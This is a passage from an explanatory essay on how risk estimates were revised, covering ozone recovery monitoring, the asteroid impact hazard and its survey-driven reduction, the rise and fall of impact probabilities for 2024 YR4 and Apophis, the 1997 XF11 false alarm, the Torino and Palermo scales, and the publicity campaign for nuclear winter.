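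The ozone layer may recover later than expected. The Protocol exempts gases that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators expected only about 0.5 percent to escape and production to decline. An April 2026 study, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), put the leakage at about 3.6 percent and found that use of these gases as raw material had grown by 163 percent since 2000. The study estimated that, at current rates, recovery at mid-latitudes could be delayed by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11.

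### How monitoring caught a breach

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been declining only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so somebody was apparently making CFC-11 illegally.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, but there were too few stations to locate the rest. Government reports alone would not have revealed the breach. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

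That kind of check is becoming harder. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. In November 2026, members of the Protocol discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they acknowledged the need but could not agree on matters such as arrangements for host countries, and adopted no decision.

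## How did counting asteroids lower the estimated risk?

In 1993 astronomers had found fewer than one in ten of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km. By 2025 they had found about 95 percent, and no known asteroid had a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, so the estimated number of deaths per year from impacts fell by about nine-tenths. Large asteroids still hit the Earth as often, on average, as they did before the search. In the ozone case, governments reduced the hazard itself by cutting emissions, which is partly why the ozone forecasts went untested.

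### The 1994 calculation

The American planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison published the first widely cited estimate of the risk in *Nature* in 1994. *The Impact Hazard*, by Morrison and colleagues, gives the full calculation, which combines how often impacts of each energy occur, how many people each would kill, and the energy above which an impact would harm the whole world.

They took the frequency mainly from craters on the Moon's plains, which record about 3 billion years of impacts, and thought the average rate was right to within a factor of two. For deaths on land, they scaled up from the Tunguska explosion of 1908, when a small asteroid blew up over Siberia. The area that a blast destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy. At the world's average population density, this gives

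deaths ≈ 2,000 × Y^(2/3)

where Y is the energy in megatons. A Tunguska-sized explosion would kill about 14,000 people on average, though most would strike empty places. An impact in deep ocean could kill more, perhaps 10 million, by sending tsunamis across populated coasts.

The threshold for a global disaster was 500,000 megatons, the energy of an asteroid somewhat wider than 1.5 km. Above it, dust in the stratosphere was assumed to ruin harvests everywhere and kill 1.5 billion people, just over a quarter of the world's population at the time. The blast formula gives about 13 million deaths at that energy, so crossing the threshold multiplies the estimated death toll by more than a hundred.

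Impacts of that size or larger happen about once in 500,000 years. With round numbers, each person's yearly risk is

1/4 × 1/500,000 = 1 in 2,000,000,

or about 1 in 30,000 over a life of 65 years. The published lifetime figure was about 1 in 20,000. It is higher partly because it includes tsunamis, and partly because 1.5 billion was slightly more than a quarter of humanity. The authors gave a range of 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

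Impacts just above the threshold account for most of this risk. Averaged over very long periods, they would kill about 3,000 people a year, compared with tens a year for Tunguska-sized explosions. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs might kill everyone, but such impacts happen only about once in 100 million years, or an average of 50 deaths a year. Morrison and his co-authors therefore recommended looking for the large asteroids first.

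### What a survey can change

Morrison had already led a NASA group that proposed such a search, called Spaceguard, at the request of the US Congress. The group wanted six telescopes around the world, each with a mirror 2.5 metres across. At the discovery rate of the time, listing nearly all asteroids wider than 1 km would have taken several centuries, but the group thought its network could do it in about 25 years. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 percent of these asteroids within a decade. *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) reports that two telescopes in New Mexico, each only 1 metre across, dominated the search.

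Once astronomers find an asteroid, they can calculate where it will be for about the next century. Suppose a large asteroid hits Earth once every 500,000 years on average, which makes the chance of an impact in the coming century 1 in 5,000. If a survey finds 90 percent of the large asteroids and none of them will hit in that time, only the other 10 percent still pose a risk, and the estimated chance falls to about 1 in 50,000.

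This fall was very likely but not guaranteed. On the same figures, the survey had about a 1 in 5,600 chance of finding an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. The estimated risk would then have risen close to certainty, though with decades of warning and perhaps enough time to deflect the asteroid.

A survey can remove most of the estimated risk for the next hundred years, but not for the next million. The long-run impact rate stays the same because asteroids from the belt between Mars and Jupiter keep replacing those that hit a planet or fall into the Sun.

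Surveys also help much less with comets from the outer solar system, which may appear only about a year before they reach Earth. In 1993 Morrison and his co-authors attributed about a quarter of the total risk to previously unknown comets. If they had been right, even a perfect survey of asteroids would not have reduced that quarter. Later NASA studies lowered the estimate to about 1 percent.

### How many deaths a year remain?

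Chapman's 2004 paper separates the effect of revised estimates on expected deaths from the effect of discovering asteroids. Astronomers had lowered their estimate of the number of large asteroids and raised their estimate of the size needed for a global disaster. Together these revisions cut the yearly average by a factor of about 3, from about 3,000 deaths to 1,090. Discoveries would cut it by a further factor of 7, to 155, once Spaceguard reached its goal.

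Later estimates of the remaining deaths are close to his.

| Estimate | Deaths a year if astronomers had found no asteroids | Deaths a year remaining | Remaining deaths from global effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, 2004 | 1,090 | 155, with 90% of large asteroids found | 88 |
| Boslough and colleagues, 2015 | 1,427 | 145, as of August 2014 | Not given |
| Mathias and colleagues, 2017 | 2,500 | 180, projected for 2023 | 170 |

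The second row comes from *Updated Population and Risk Assessment for Airbursts from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* (Boslough, Brown and Harris, 2015). The third comes from *Ensemble Risk Assessment in Support of the 2016 NEO Science Definition Team* (Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues, 2017). Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues did the calculations for a NASA study and called the victims "casualties".

The first and last rows agree partly by coincidence. Chapman expected 51 of the remaining deaths to come from impacts on land and 16 from tsunamis. The 2017 team expected 10 from land impacts and less than 1 from tsunamis, but twice as many from global effects as Chapman did. The team had rebuilt all three damage models, and the changes largely offset one another.

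Chapman's tsunami figure also depends heavily on a single judgement. He took a NASA estimate of how many people the waves would reach and divided it by ten, because warnings and evacuation have usually saved about nine-tenths of the people in a flooded zone. Without that step, his remaining total would have been about 300.

### Revising the number of asteroids

Astronomers were also revising their estimate of the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, which had long been about 1,500. Around 2000 they argued publicly over whether the number was as low as 700 or at least 1,100, as Chapman described in 2001. The answer affected whether NASA could meet its goal of finding 90 percent of these asteroids without larger telescopes.

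In 2001 a team using the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a project to map a quarter of the sky, lowered the estimated chance of a catastrophic impact in the next century from about 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 5,000. SpaceRef's *Sky survey lowers estimate of asteroid impact risk* reports that earlier studies of the asteroid belt could detect only bodies of about 5 km or more, and astronomers had extrapolated from these to estimate the number of smaller ones. The Sloan telescope could detect the smaller ones directly, and the team found about 700,000 asteroids wider than 1 km instead of the expected 2 million.

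The Sloan team estimated the impact rate without observing near-Earth asteroids. It assumed that a 10 km asteroid hits the Earth every 100 million years, based on the one that killed the dinosaurs, and multiplied that rate by the ratio of 1 km to 10 km asteroids in the asteroid belt. The resulting odds of 1 in 5,000 per century mean one impact every 500,000 years, so the ratio must have been about 200. The lead researcher, Zeljko Ivezic, acknowledged that a single ancient event is weak evidence for a rate. But a group in Arizona was about to publish a similar rate based on near-Earth asteroids, which made the result much more believable.

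Estimates for small asteroids moved in both directions. The astronomer Alan Harris calculated that a Tunguska-sized asteroid hits the Earth about once every 1,000 years, instead of once every 100 as astronomers had thought, according to *Small asteroid impact risk reduced* (2002). In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of about 500 kilotons of TNT. Peter Brown and colleagues reviewed two decades of records of such explosions and suggested that there might be ten times as many asteroids tens of metres wide as telescope surveys implied.

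One explosion in 20 years is weak evidence of the average rate, and Boslough's group, which included Brown and Harris, pointed out that people would probably have noticed a similar event much earlier. But the disagreement prompted the group to re-examine the telescope estimates. Harris's method uses the share of detections that are repeats. If a survey detects ten asteroids of some size and five are already in the catalogue, this suggests that astronomers have found roughly half of all asteroids of that size. The true share is lower, because the asteroids that are easiest to see are found first and detected repeatedly. To correct for this, the researchers simulated a survey of 100,000 invented asteroids, for which they knew the true share.

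A better simulation and newer data raised the estimated number of Chelyabinsk-sized asteroids by a factor of 2.6 and doubled the estimate for Tunguska-sized ones. The expected interval between Tunguska-sized impacts fell to 500 years. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 2002 estimate of 1,000 years, because simulations by Boslough and a colleague had also cut the estimated energy of the 1908 Tunguska explosion from 10–20 megatons to 3–5. An asteroid about 40 metres wide could have caused it, and smaller asteroids are more common.

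Boslough's group also concluded that most such explosions do more damage than a nuclear bomb of the same energy, because the falling debris carries energy downwards. Together, the two changes raised the original total risk by only 5 percent, from 1,363 deaths a year to 1,427, because large asteroids account for most of it. The changes had a much larger effect on the estimated risk that will remain once astronomers have found 90 percent of asteroids wider than 140 metres, the target Congress set in 2005. That estimate rose from 5 deaths a year to 36.

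### How big is a point of light?

Most telescopes measure an asteroid's brightness, not its size. A large dark asteroid can look exactly like a small pale one. Astronomers convert brightness to diameter with the formula

D = 1,329 km × 10^(−H/5) / √p

where H is the brightness on astronomers' scale, corrected for distance, and p is the albedo, the fraction of sunlight that the surface reflects. They usually assume an albedo of 0.14, at which an asteroid with H = 17.75 is 1 km wide. If its albedo is really 0.05, it is about 1.7 km wide. At the same density and speed, it would hit with nearly five times the energy.

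NASA's NEOWISE project reduced this problem by measuring the heat that asteroids give off, which depends much less on how pale they are. In 2011 its team estimated that there were 981 near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 km, give or take 19. *NEOMOD 3* (2024) estimates 830, give or take 60, so the two ranges do not overlap. For asteroids wider than 100 metres, *NEOMOD 3* gives the higher estimate, about 30,000 compared with 20,500 from NEOWISE.

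*NEOMOD 3* attributes the gap for large asteroids to an approximate method in the earlier study. It uses the NEOWISE distribution of albedos, which it identifies as its largest known source of error, so it is not an independent check on the NEOWISE measurements. As with the ozone forecasts of 1979, at least one team had stated too narrow a range.

### How complete is the survey now?

When most asteroids have been found, a small error in the estimated total can cause a large error in the estimated number left to find. In 2017 a correction lowered the estimated total of asteroids wider than 1 km by 7 percent, from 990 to 921. Astronomers had already found 884, so the estimated number left to find fell from 106 to 37, as Universe Today reported, a drop of almost two-thirds.

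NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 asteroids found and an estimated 50 left to find, which makes the survey about 95 percent complete. The number found was lower than in 2017 even though discoveries had continued, presumably because astronomers had recalculated the brightness of some known asteroids. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024) gives a higher total of 964 and a lower completeness of 88 percent, which would leave about 115 to find.

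Boslough's group calculates the average time between impacts by dividing 474 million years by the number of asteroids.

| Asteroids wider than 1 km | Average time between impacts | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (924) | About 510,000 years | 1 in 5,100 |
| Undiscovered, on NASA's count (50) | About 9.5 million years | 1 in 95,000 |
| Undiscovered, on the ATLAS count (115) | About 4.1 million years | 1 in 41,000 |

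The two counts differ by only 4 percent in the total, but the remaining risks calculated from them differ by a factor of more than 2. Both are far below the risk before the survey.

Astronomers have made less progress with smaller asteroids. According to NASA's 2025 figures, they had found 11,373 of those wider than 140 metres, or 45 percent, and had about 14,000 left to find. NASA's planetary defense officer, Kelly Fast, put the share at about 40 percent (Washington Times, February 2026). The 2005 law had set a 2020 deadline for finding 90 percent. *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, a NASA study (Stokes, Barbee and colleagues, 2017), concluded that meeting the target would require a telescope in space. The catalogue of near-Earth asteroids of all sizes reached 43,227 at the start of December 2026 (ESA, *Newsletter December 2026*), but most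 new discoveries are small.

All these completeness figures depend on undiscovered asteroids having orbits like those of known ones. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that this was wrong by comparing estimates, going back to 1941, of how often asteroids wider than 140 metres hit the Earth. The estimates range from once in 2,000 years to once in 100,000 but show no clear trend, even though astronomers have found thousands more asteroids since the early estimates. If surveys had kept missing a large group of asteroids with unusual orbits, the estimates should have shifted as telescopes improved. The paper concluded that the missing asteroids are probably "known unknowns", with a possible exception for objects from outside the solar system.

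Their own estimate of about once in 11,000 years was rough, because only three of the 5 million asteroids they simulated for 150 years each hit the Earth. Chance alone could easily have produced one hit or six.

### The threshold that counting cannot settle

Surveys cannot show how large an impact it would take to ruin harvests around the world, so Morrison and his co-authors based their threshold on calculations by Brian Toon, one of the TTAPS scientists, and his colleagues. These calculations resemble those for nuclear winter, but with fine rock dust instead of soot.

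Toon's group calculated that an impact of 100,000 megatons on land would raise enough dust to produce an optical depth of about 1. The effects would resemble those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, with crop losses in at least some regions. At 1 million megatons, the optical depth would be about 10, less than 1 percent of sunlight would get through, and temperatures would drop below freezing around the world. The group called the range between these energies a "grey area", and the threshold of 500,000 megatons is towards its upper end.

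Morrison and his co-authors thought the true threshold could be ten times lower or higher. This uncertainty accounts for their whole published range of lifetime odds, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. Researchers have not narrowed the uncertainty much since. Chapman used a diameter of 1.5 km in 2001 and a range of 1.5 to 3 km in 2004, which is an eightfold difference in energy. The National Academies report *Defending Planet Earth* gives about 2 to 3 km but notes that the minimum is still uncertain.

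The death toll at the threshold is even less certain. Chapman and Morrison defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills at least a quarter of humanity, a figure that didn't come from a model, and then estimated how much dust it would take. The number of deaths depends on food stocks, trade and governments as well as on the physics of cooling. For the 2017 study, Mathias and colleagues replaced the fixed share with a range of possible death rates at each impact energy, which represents the uncertainty better but doesn't reduce it.

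In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter, the largest with about the energy of an impact at the threshold. They left black patches in Jupiter's stratosphere, several of them larger than the Earth, which lasted for months. This supports the claim that a large impact can spread dark material high in an atmosphere. But it was only a partial test, because Jupiter has no solid surface for an impact to turn into dust, and the event couldn't show how an impact would affect crops.

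The estimates in Chapman's 2004 paper are much more uncertain for global effects than for land impacts. He put the remaining deaths from land impacts at 28 to 86 a year, a factor of 3, and those from global effects at 3 to 695 a year, a factor of more than 200.

The survey lowered the estimated risk whatever the threshold is. Boslough and his co-authors did not trust their absolute death rates, but they had more confidence in their comparison of the risk before and after the survey, because an error in the assumed number of deaths affects both figures alike. Ozone negotiators had been able to compare policies with similar confidence by using chlorine levels.

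The remaining risk still depends on how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe. By 2004, astronomers believed they had found every near-Earth asteroid wider than 3 km. If only asteroids of that size can cause a global catastrophe, the surveys have already ruled out nearly all of the danger from asteroids this century. But Chapman and Morrison thought the threshold might be as low as 20,000 megatons, the impact energy of an asteroid about 700 metres wide. Asteroids of that size are far more common, and astronomers have found a smaller share of them, so the remaining risk would be higher than estimated with a 1.5 km threshold.

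## Why does one asteroid's impact probability rise before it falls?

On 27 December 2024 astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid about 60 metres wide, now called 2024 YR4. At first they put its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 at about 0.05 percent. Over the next seven weeks the estimate rose to 3.1 percent, and six days later it was down to 0.004 percent. Surveys lower the total risk from asteroids, but they also find individual asteroids whose orbits astronomers don't yet know well. As astronomers refine such an orbit, the estimated chance of an impact often rises before it falls sharply, so the changes for 2024 YR4 did not mean that they had made a mistake.

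### The share of paths that hit the Earth

Every measurement of an asteroid's position has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the same observations. Farnocchia (2016), in *Impact hazard monitoring*, describes the most direct way to turn them into a probability. A computer picks a large number of orbits that fit, follows each one into the future and counts how many hit the Earth:

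impact probability = orbits that hit / orbits tried.

This method is reliable but slow. Detecting a one-in-a-million chance requires computing about 4 million orbits, which takes a few days on a single processor core.

If astronomers have an asteroid's orbital period slightly wrong, it will arrive earlier or later than predicted, and the error grows with every lap of the Sun. Sideways errors do not build up in this way, so after some years the asteroid's possible positions form a long, thin streak along its orbit. The main warning systems save computation by treating this streak as a line, and testing a few thousand orbits along it is usually enough.

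Suppose the line is 1,000,000 km long and passes through the Earth, and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The Earth is 12,742 km across, so the chance of an impact is

12,742 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3 percent.

New observations then shorten the line to 400,000 km. If the Earth is still on it, the chance becomes

12,742 / 400,000 ≈ 3.2 percent.

New observations narrow the range of positions where the asteroid could be when it reaches Earth's orbit, though its actual path hasn't changed. If Earth is still within that range, the impact probability rises because "Earth now covers a larger fraction of the uncertainty," as Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) put it in The Star's *Ever-shifting odds of an asteroid strike* (2025). If the narrower range no longer includes Earth, the probability falls to zero.

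Real calculations are more complicated in two ways. The Earth's gravity pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise just miss, so the target is larger than the planet. Its radius is

b = R × √(1 + (11.2 / v)²)

where R is the Earth's radius, v is the asteroid's speed in kilometres per second before the Earth's pull accelerates it, and 11.2 is the Earth's escape velocity in the same units. For 2024 YR4, v is about 13, which makes the target about a third wider than the Earth. For a slower asteroid called Apophis, v is 5.9 and the target is more than twice as wide as the Earth.

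The asteroid is also more likely to be near the middle of the line than near its ends. When the impact probability for Apophis peaked in December 2004, the Earth covered the stretch of the line between about 1.0 and 1.1 standard deviations from the asteroid's best-estimate position. About 2.3 percent of the area under a bell curve lies there, which is close to JPL's figure of 2.7 percent. Because a bell curve has no sharp ends, the probability often falls towards zero over several days instead of all at once.

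### What a good forecaster expects tomorrow

In the example, a line 40 percent as long has about a 40 percent chance of still including the Earth. The average of the two possible results is

0.4 × 3.2% + 0.6 × 0% ≈ 1.3%,

the same as before the new observations. This is true of any well-calibrated forecaster, meaning one whose 1 percent forecasts come true 1 percent of the time. The expected value of tomorrow's probability equals today's. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, as the biostatistician Lumley (2025) explained during the 2024 YR4 alarm.

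Astronomers can still predict that a figure will probably rise. Suppose the chance of impact is 2 percent today and tonight's observations will shorten the line by 5 percent. Tomorrow's figure has a 95 percent chance of being about 2.1 percent and a 5 percent chance of being zero. The average is still 2 percent because the possible fall, though unlikely, is much larger than the rise. After many such nights, the Earth will probably no longer be on the line, and the figure will be zero. This is why the European Space Agency (ESA) could say on 6 February 2025 that it expected the figure for 2024 YR4 to rise first and then fall.

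A forecaster who expects next week's estimate to be higher on average should raise the current estimate now. If an agency's estimates keep drifting in a direction that others could have predicted, the agency is probably ignoring something it already knows or misjudging the errors in its data.

The rule also limits how often large rises can happen. An asteroid that starts at 0.05 percent has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 1 percent. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that two or three asteroids a year now reach the lowest warning level, as 2024 YR4 did soon after its discovery. At that rate, about 60 would reach it in 25 years, and if they all started at 0.05 percent, no more than about 3 should reach 1 percent. Two asteroids large enough to cause serious damage, Apophis and 2024 YR4, reached 1 percent in the past 25 years.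 This is a rough check, because starting probabilities vary and surveys used to find fewer asteroids, but it gives no sign that the calculated probabilities are too high.

Sometimes the probability keeps rising. By August 2015 astronomers had discovered two small asteroids, each about 20 hours before it hit the Earth. Farnocchia reports that for one of them, 2014 AA, the seven observations made before the impact are enough to give an impact probability above 99 percent.

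### 1997 XF11

The first big alarm, in March 1998, was a mistake. Brian Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center at Harvard, which collects asteroid observations worldwide. On 11 March he announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, was "virtually certain" to pass closer to the Earth than the Moon is in October 2028, and that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". The announcement made headlines around the world the next day.

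Marsden had not calculated a probability. *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth*, a note from June 1998, calls his statement "largely subjective". Chapman (1998), in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*, criticizes him for not checking the result with other institutions first. Those institutions could not fully check it because the centre had held back new observations for a month. Once Marsden released the data, Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans at JPL and Karri Muinonen in Helsinki found within hours that the chance of an impact in 2028 was essentially zero.

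In *Could Asteroid 1997 XF11 Collide with Earth?*, Chodas and Yeomans (1998) explain why the asteroid would miss even though nobody could say exactly how far away it would pass. The distance was uncertain because the region of possible positions was more than 1,000 times as long as it was wide. But the whole region lay to one side of the Earth, and its nearest point was about 28,000 km away.

On 12 March astronomers found 1990 images of the asteroid, and JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) gave a new miss distance of about 960,000 km. Chapman complains that the public believed these images had ruled out an impact, when the earlier observations had already done so.

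Marsden (1999), in *1997 XF11*, defended the announcement, arguing that astronomers had largely ignored the asteroid until then and that the publicity led them to search for old images. He also estimated that the observations available in March had left a chance of up to about 1 in 100,000 that the asteroid would hit some years after 2028. These are good arguments for sharing data early, but they do not excuse the wording, which gave no probability and which some readers took to mean about 1 in 1,000.

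### Apophis

Astronomers discovered Apophis, first called 2004 MN4, in June 2004, lost it after two nights, and found it again on 18 December. It was 300 to 400 metres wide, large enough to devastate a region. *Potential impact detection for Near-Earth asteroids* (Chesley 2006) gives the history of the estimates. On 20 December, JPL's automatic system, Sentry, calculated a 0.02 percent chance of an impact on 13 April 2029. The June observations should have improved the estimate, but they contained large errors, partly because of a clock problem, so one of the discoverers remeasured the images.

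On 23 December 2004 JPL and NEODyS, a separate system in Italy and Spain, posted a 0.4 percent probability that Apophis would hit Earth in 2029. The probability rose to 1.6 percent the next day and to 2.7 percent on 27 December. Later that day the Spacewatch survey reported faint images of the asteroid from March, which ruled out the 2029 impact.

This time the two systems had checked each other's results. Binzel (2004) wrote in *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4*, a statement for the International Astronomical Union (IAU), that this satisfied the union's requirements for a technical review. The first public notice, reproduced by SpaceRef, warned that the odds would probably change from day to day and eventually go to zero. Few journalists followed the story for long, and Morrison (2005), in *NEO News (01/27/05) MN4 & Deep Impact*, points out that the Indian Ocean tsunami struck on 26 December.

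The all-clear was correct, but its error range was too narrow. Using the March images, astronomers calculated that Apophis would pass 10.1 Earth radii from Earth's centre, give or take 2.6. A month later, radar measurements changed the estimate to 5.6, give or take 1.6. The two ranges did not overlap, though each covered three standard deviations and they almost certainly should have. Chesley attributes the discrepancy to systematic errors in measurements of the March images. The same kind of error could produce a false all-clear for an asteroid on a closer path.

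### 2024 YR4

By the third alarm, ESA also had a warning system, so three centres were calculating the odds separately. The table gives JPL's figures.

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | The three centres check their results before posting them |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | The other two centres' figures are higher, at 0.99% and 0.89% |
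| 29 January | 1.3% | Astronomers formally notify the United Nations |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Peak; ESA's figure is 2.8% and NEODyS's is 2.3% |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New observations roughly halve the figure |
| 24 February | 0.004% | Closing notice |

NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) describes 3.1 percent as the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an asteroid of this size or larger. The other centres' estimates peaked lower, which shows how much the result depended on how each team treated the observations. JPL's update that day used only two new measurements, from two telescopes.

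In mid-January Farnocchia simulated future observations and told NASA there was a 70 percent chance that the impact probability would rise above 1 percent. Borzych reports that such simulations helped officials make better recommendations. By the expected-value rule, this forecast could be right only if the probability was already at least 0.7 percent. JPL's own figure on 21 January was lower than that and the other centres' figures were higher, so the forecast fits their estimates better than JPL's.

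Radar might have ended the alarm much earlier. The radar at Goldstone in California could have observed the asteroid only until about 29 December, before anyone knew it deserved attention. The more powerful radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico had been out of action since 2020. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at JPL, thought observations from Arecibo would probably have shown early on that 2024 YR4 was not a threat.

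The line of possible positions still included the Moon after it no longer included the Earth. Smithsonian magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat* gives the chance of a lunar impact, as of 24 February 2025, as 1.7 percent. It later reached 3.8 percent, and observations with the James Webb Space Telescope in May raised it to 4.3 percent, according to *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025). The asteroid then faded from view, and most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see it again.

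However, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) explains, a team worked out that Webb might be able to detect the asteroid during two short periods in February 2026. The attempt succeeded. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that the asteroid will pass the Moon at a distance of 22,900 km, give or take 800 km. The same observations ruled out any impact with the Earth for the next 100 years. The probability of a lunar impact followed the same pattern as the earlier probability of an Earth impact, rising from 1.7 to 4.3 percent and then dropping to zero.

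### Checking before announcing

After the 1998 alarm, the Minor Planet Center began to release observations of near-Earth asteroids every day. Sentry and NEODyS can calculate any impact risks within hours. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) coordinates observers and orbit specialists. Its *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025) gives two reasons for having several centres calculate impact risks: comparing their results shows how much depends on software and assumptions, and the others can carry on if one goes offline. This backup was nearly needed in January 2025, when wildfires forced JPL to close its buildings and shut down its servers, but Farnocchia kept working from his home in Idaho.

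The centres use the same observations, so their agreement is little evidence that those observations are right. The nuclear winter teams of the 1980s had a similar problem with their shared soot figures. Astronomers reduce the problem by observing an asteroid with two or three telescopes at once, which exposes errors at any one of them. In 2025 they also rejected a supposed image of 2024 YR4 from 2018, because the asteroid would have been too faint for that telescope to detect.

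Checking an estimate is harder when the impact might be only days away. In January 2004 some specialists believed for a few hours that a newly found object about 30 metres wide had a 10 to 25 percent chance of hitting the Northern Hemisphere within days. Chapman reports that they were considering a public announcement when an amateur astronomer's observations ruled out an imminent impact. The asteroid was much farther away than they had thought.

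### The Torino and Palermo Scales

The Torino Scale rates possible impacts from 0 to 10 for the public. Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, and it is named after a 1999 conference in Turin. The rating depends on both the probability of an impact and the damage it would do. Apophis reached level 4 because it had at least a 1 percent chance of devastating a region. 2024 YR4 had a higher peak probability but reached only level 3, because it is much smaller and would have caused only localized destruction.

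The original Torino scale grouped levels 2 to 4 under the heading "events meriting concern", and a news report repeated the phrase when Apophis reached level 4. The 2005 revision changed the heading to "meriting attention by astronomers" and the label for level 1 from "events meriting careful monitoring" to "normal". The new description of level 4 says that further observations will most likely return the asteroid to level 0, and that it merits public attention if the encounter is less than a decade away. Binzel had already used this description in his statement of 30 December 2004. Readers could not learn from the probability alone that such an asteroid usually returns to level 0.

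Any scale with steps can exaggerate small differences. The first three estimates for 2024 YR4 were within 20 percent of one another, but two of them put it at level 1 and JPL's put it at level 0.

Specialists use the Palermo Scale, which compares an asteroid with the background risk:

Palermo value = log₁₀(impact probability / background probability)

A Palermo Scale value of 0 means that the predicted impact is as likely as the background probability, which is the chance that some other asteroid of at least the same size will hit the Earth before the date in question. Apophis reached about +1, so its possible impact in 2029 was about ten times as likely as a random one by that date. At −2, a random impact is 100 times as likely as the predicted one. The Palermo Scale separates minor cases that would all be at level 0 on the Torino Scale. The three centres checked their results for 2024 YR4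 before posting them because its value was above −2.

### When to notify governments

IAWN issues a warning when an asteroid wider than 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. A separate group of space agencies considers planning a mission if the asteroid is also wider than 50 metres and the possible impact is within 50 years. The warning about 2024 YR4 was the first IAWN had sent to the United Nations outside an exercise. The space agencies met a week later and decided it was too early to plan a mission, because waiting for the spring observations would lose little time.

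If the probabilities are accurate, about 99 out of 100 asteroids that just cross the 1 percent threshold will miss. A long run of misses would therefore be no evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. It would take hundreds of warnings to tell whether the true rate was 1 percent or much lower.

### Did people understand the changing odds?

Borzych interviewed 36 specialists and reviewed the press coverage of 2024 YR4. Journalists often asked why the probability kept changing, even though ESA had explained the expected rise and fall in advance. He judged most reports accurate and not sensational. In the worst error he describes, a newspaper took a fairly accurate map that an amateur had posted of the strip where the asteroid might hit, and redrew the strip across several countries that were not on the original. Some smaller papers copied the mistake.

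His official review was written at NASA about an effort NASA helped lead, and it is better evidence of what journalists wrote than of what their readers understood. Hirabayashi, an asteroid researcher writing for EarthSky, was less satisfied. He argued that a probability without context may not give the public useful guidance, and suggested waiting for more data or developing new measures. In earlier opinion polls, which Chapman cites, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that many people regarded the asteroid hazard as trivial, but he also thought impacts had many of the features that make people dread a hazard. A 3 percent chance may therefore alarm some readers and mean almost nothing to others.

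Waiting for more data would avoid some confusion, but it could also hinder checks and follow-up observations. Holding back observations prevented other astronomers from checking Marsden's claim in 1998, and in December 2024 a faster alert might have given radar operators time to observe 2024 YR4. NASA expects two new observatories to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes do. In *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), Binzel predicts that low ratings on the Torino Scale will become common and "not particularly newsworthy".

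## Did public overstatement do harm?

Brian Marsden's 1998 asteroid announcement was a hurried notice from one astronomer, but the scientists who warned of nuclear winter prepared their publicity for months. In April 1983 almost 100 scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to examine the TTAPS results. *Nuclear Winter: How Much Do We Really Know?* (Maccabee, 1985) reports that the organizers of a public conference on the subject hired a public-relations agency that month, and that the agency's chairman later put the campaign's cost at $100,000.

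Carl Sagan's article appeared on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement that reached more than 10 million Americans, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. The conference opened in Washington the next day. *Science* published the TTAPS paper on 23 December, nearly eight weeks later.

### Sagan's threshold

In *Parade*, Sagan wrote that perhaps the group's greatest surprise was that 100 megatons exploded over cities could have almost as great an effect as the baseline war. He based a policy proposal on this result in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay he wrote for *Foreign Affairs* while the TTAPS paper was in press. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so he called for cuts of more than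 90 percent. He argued that below the threshold, no computer fault, miscalculation or mad leader could set off a nuclear winter, and that about a thousand warheads would still deter an attack.

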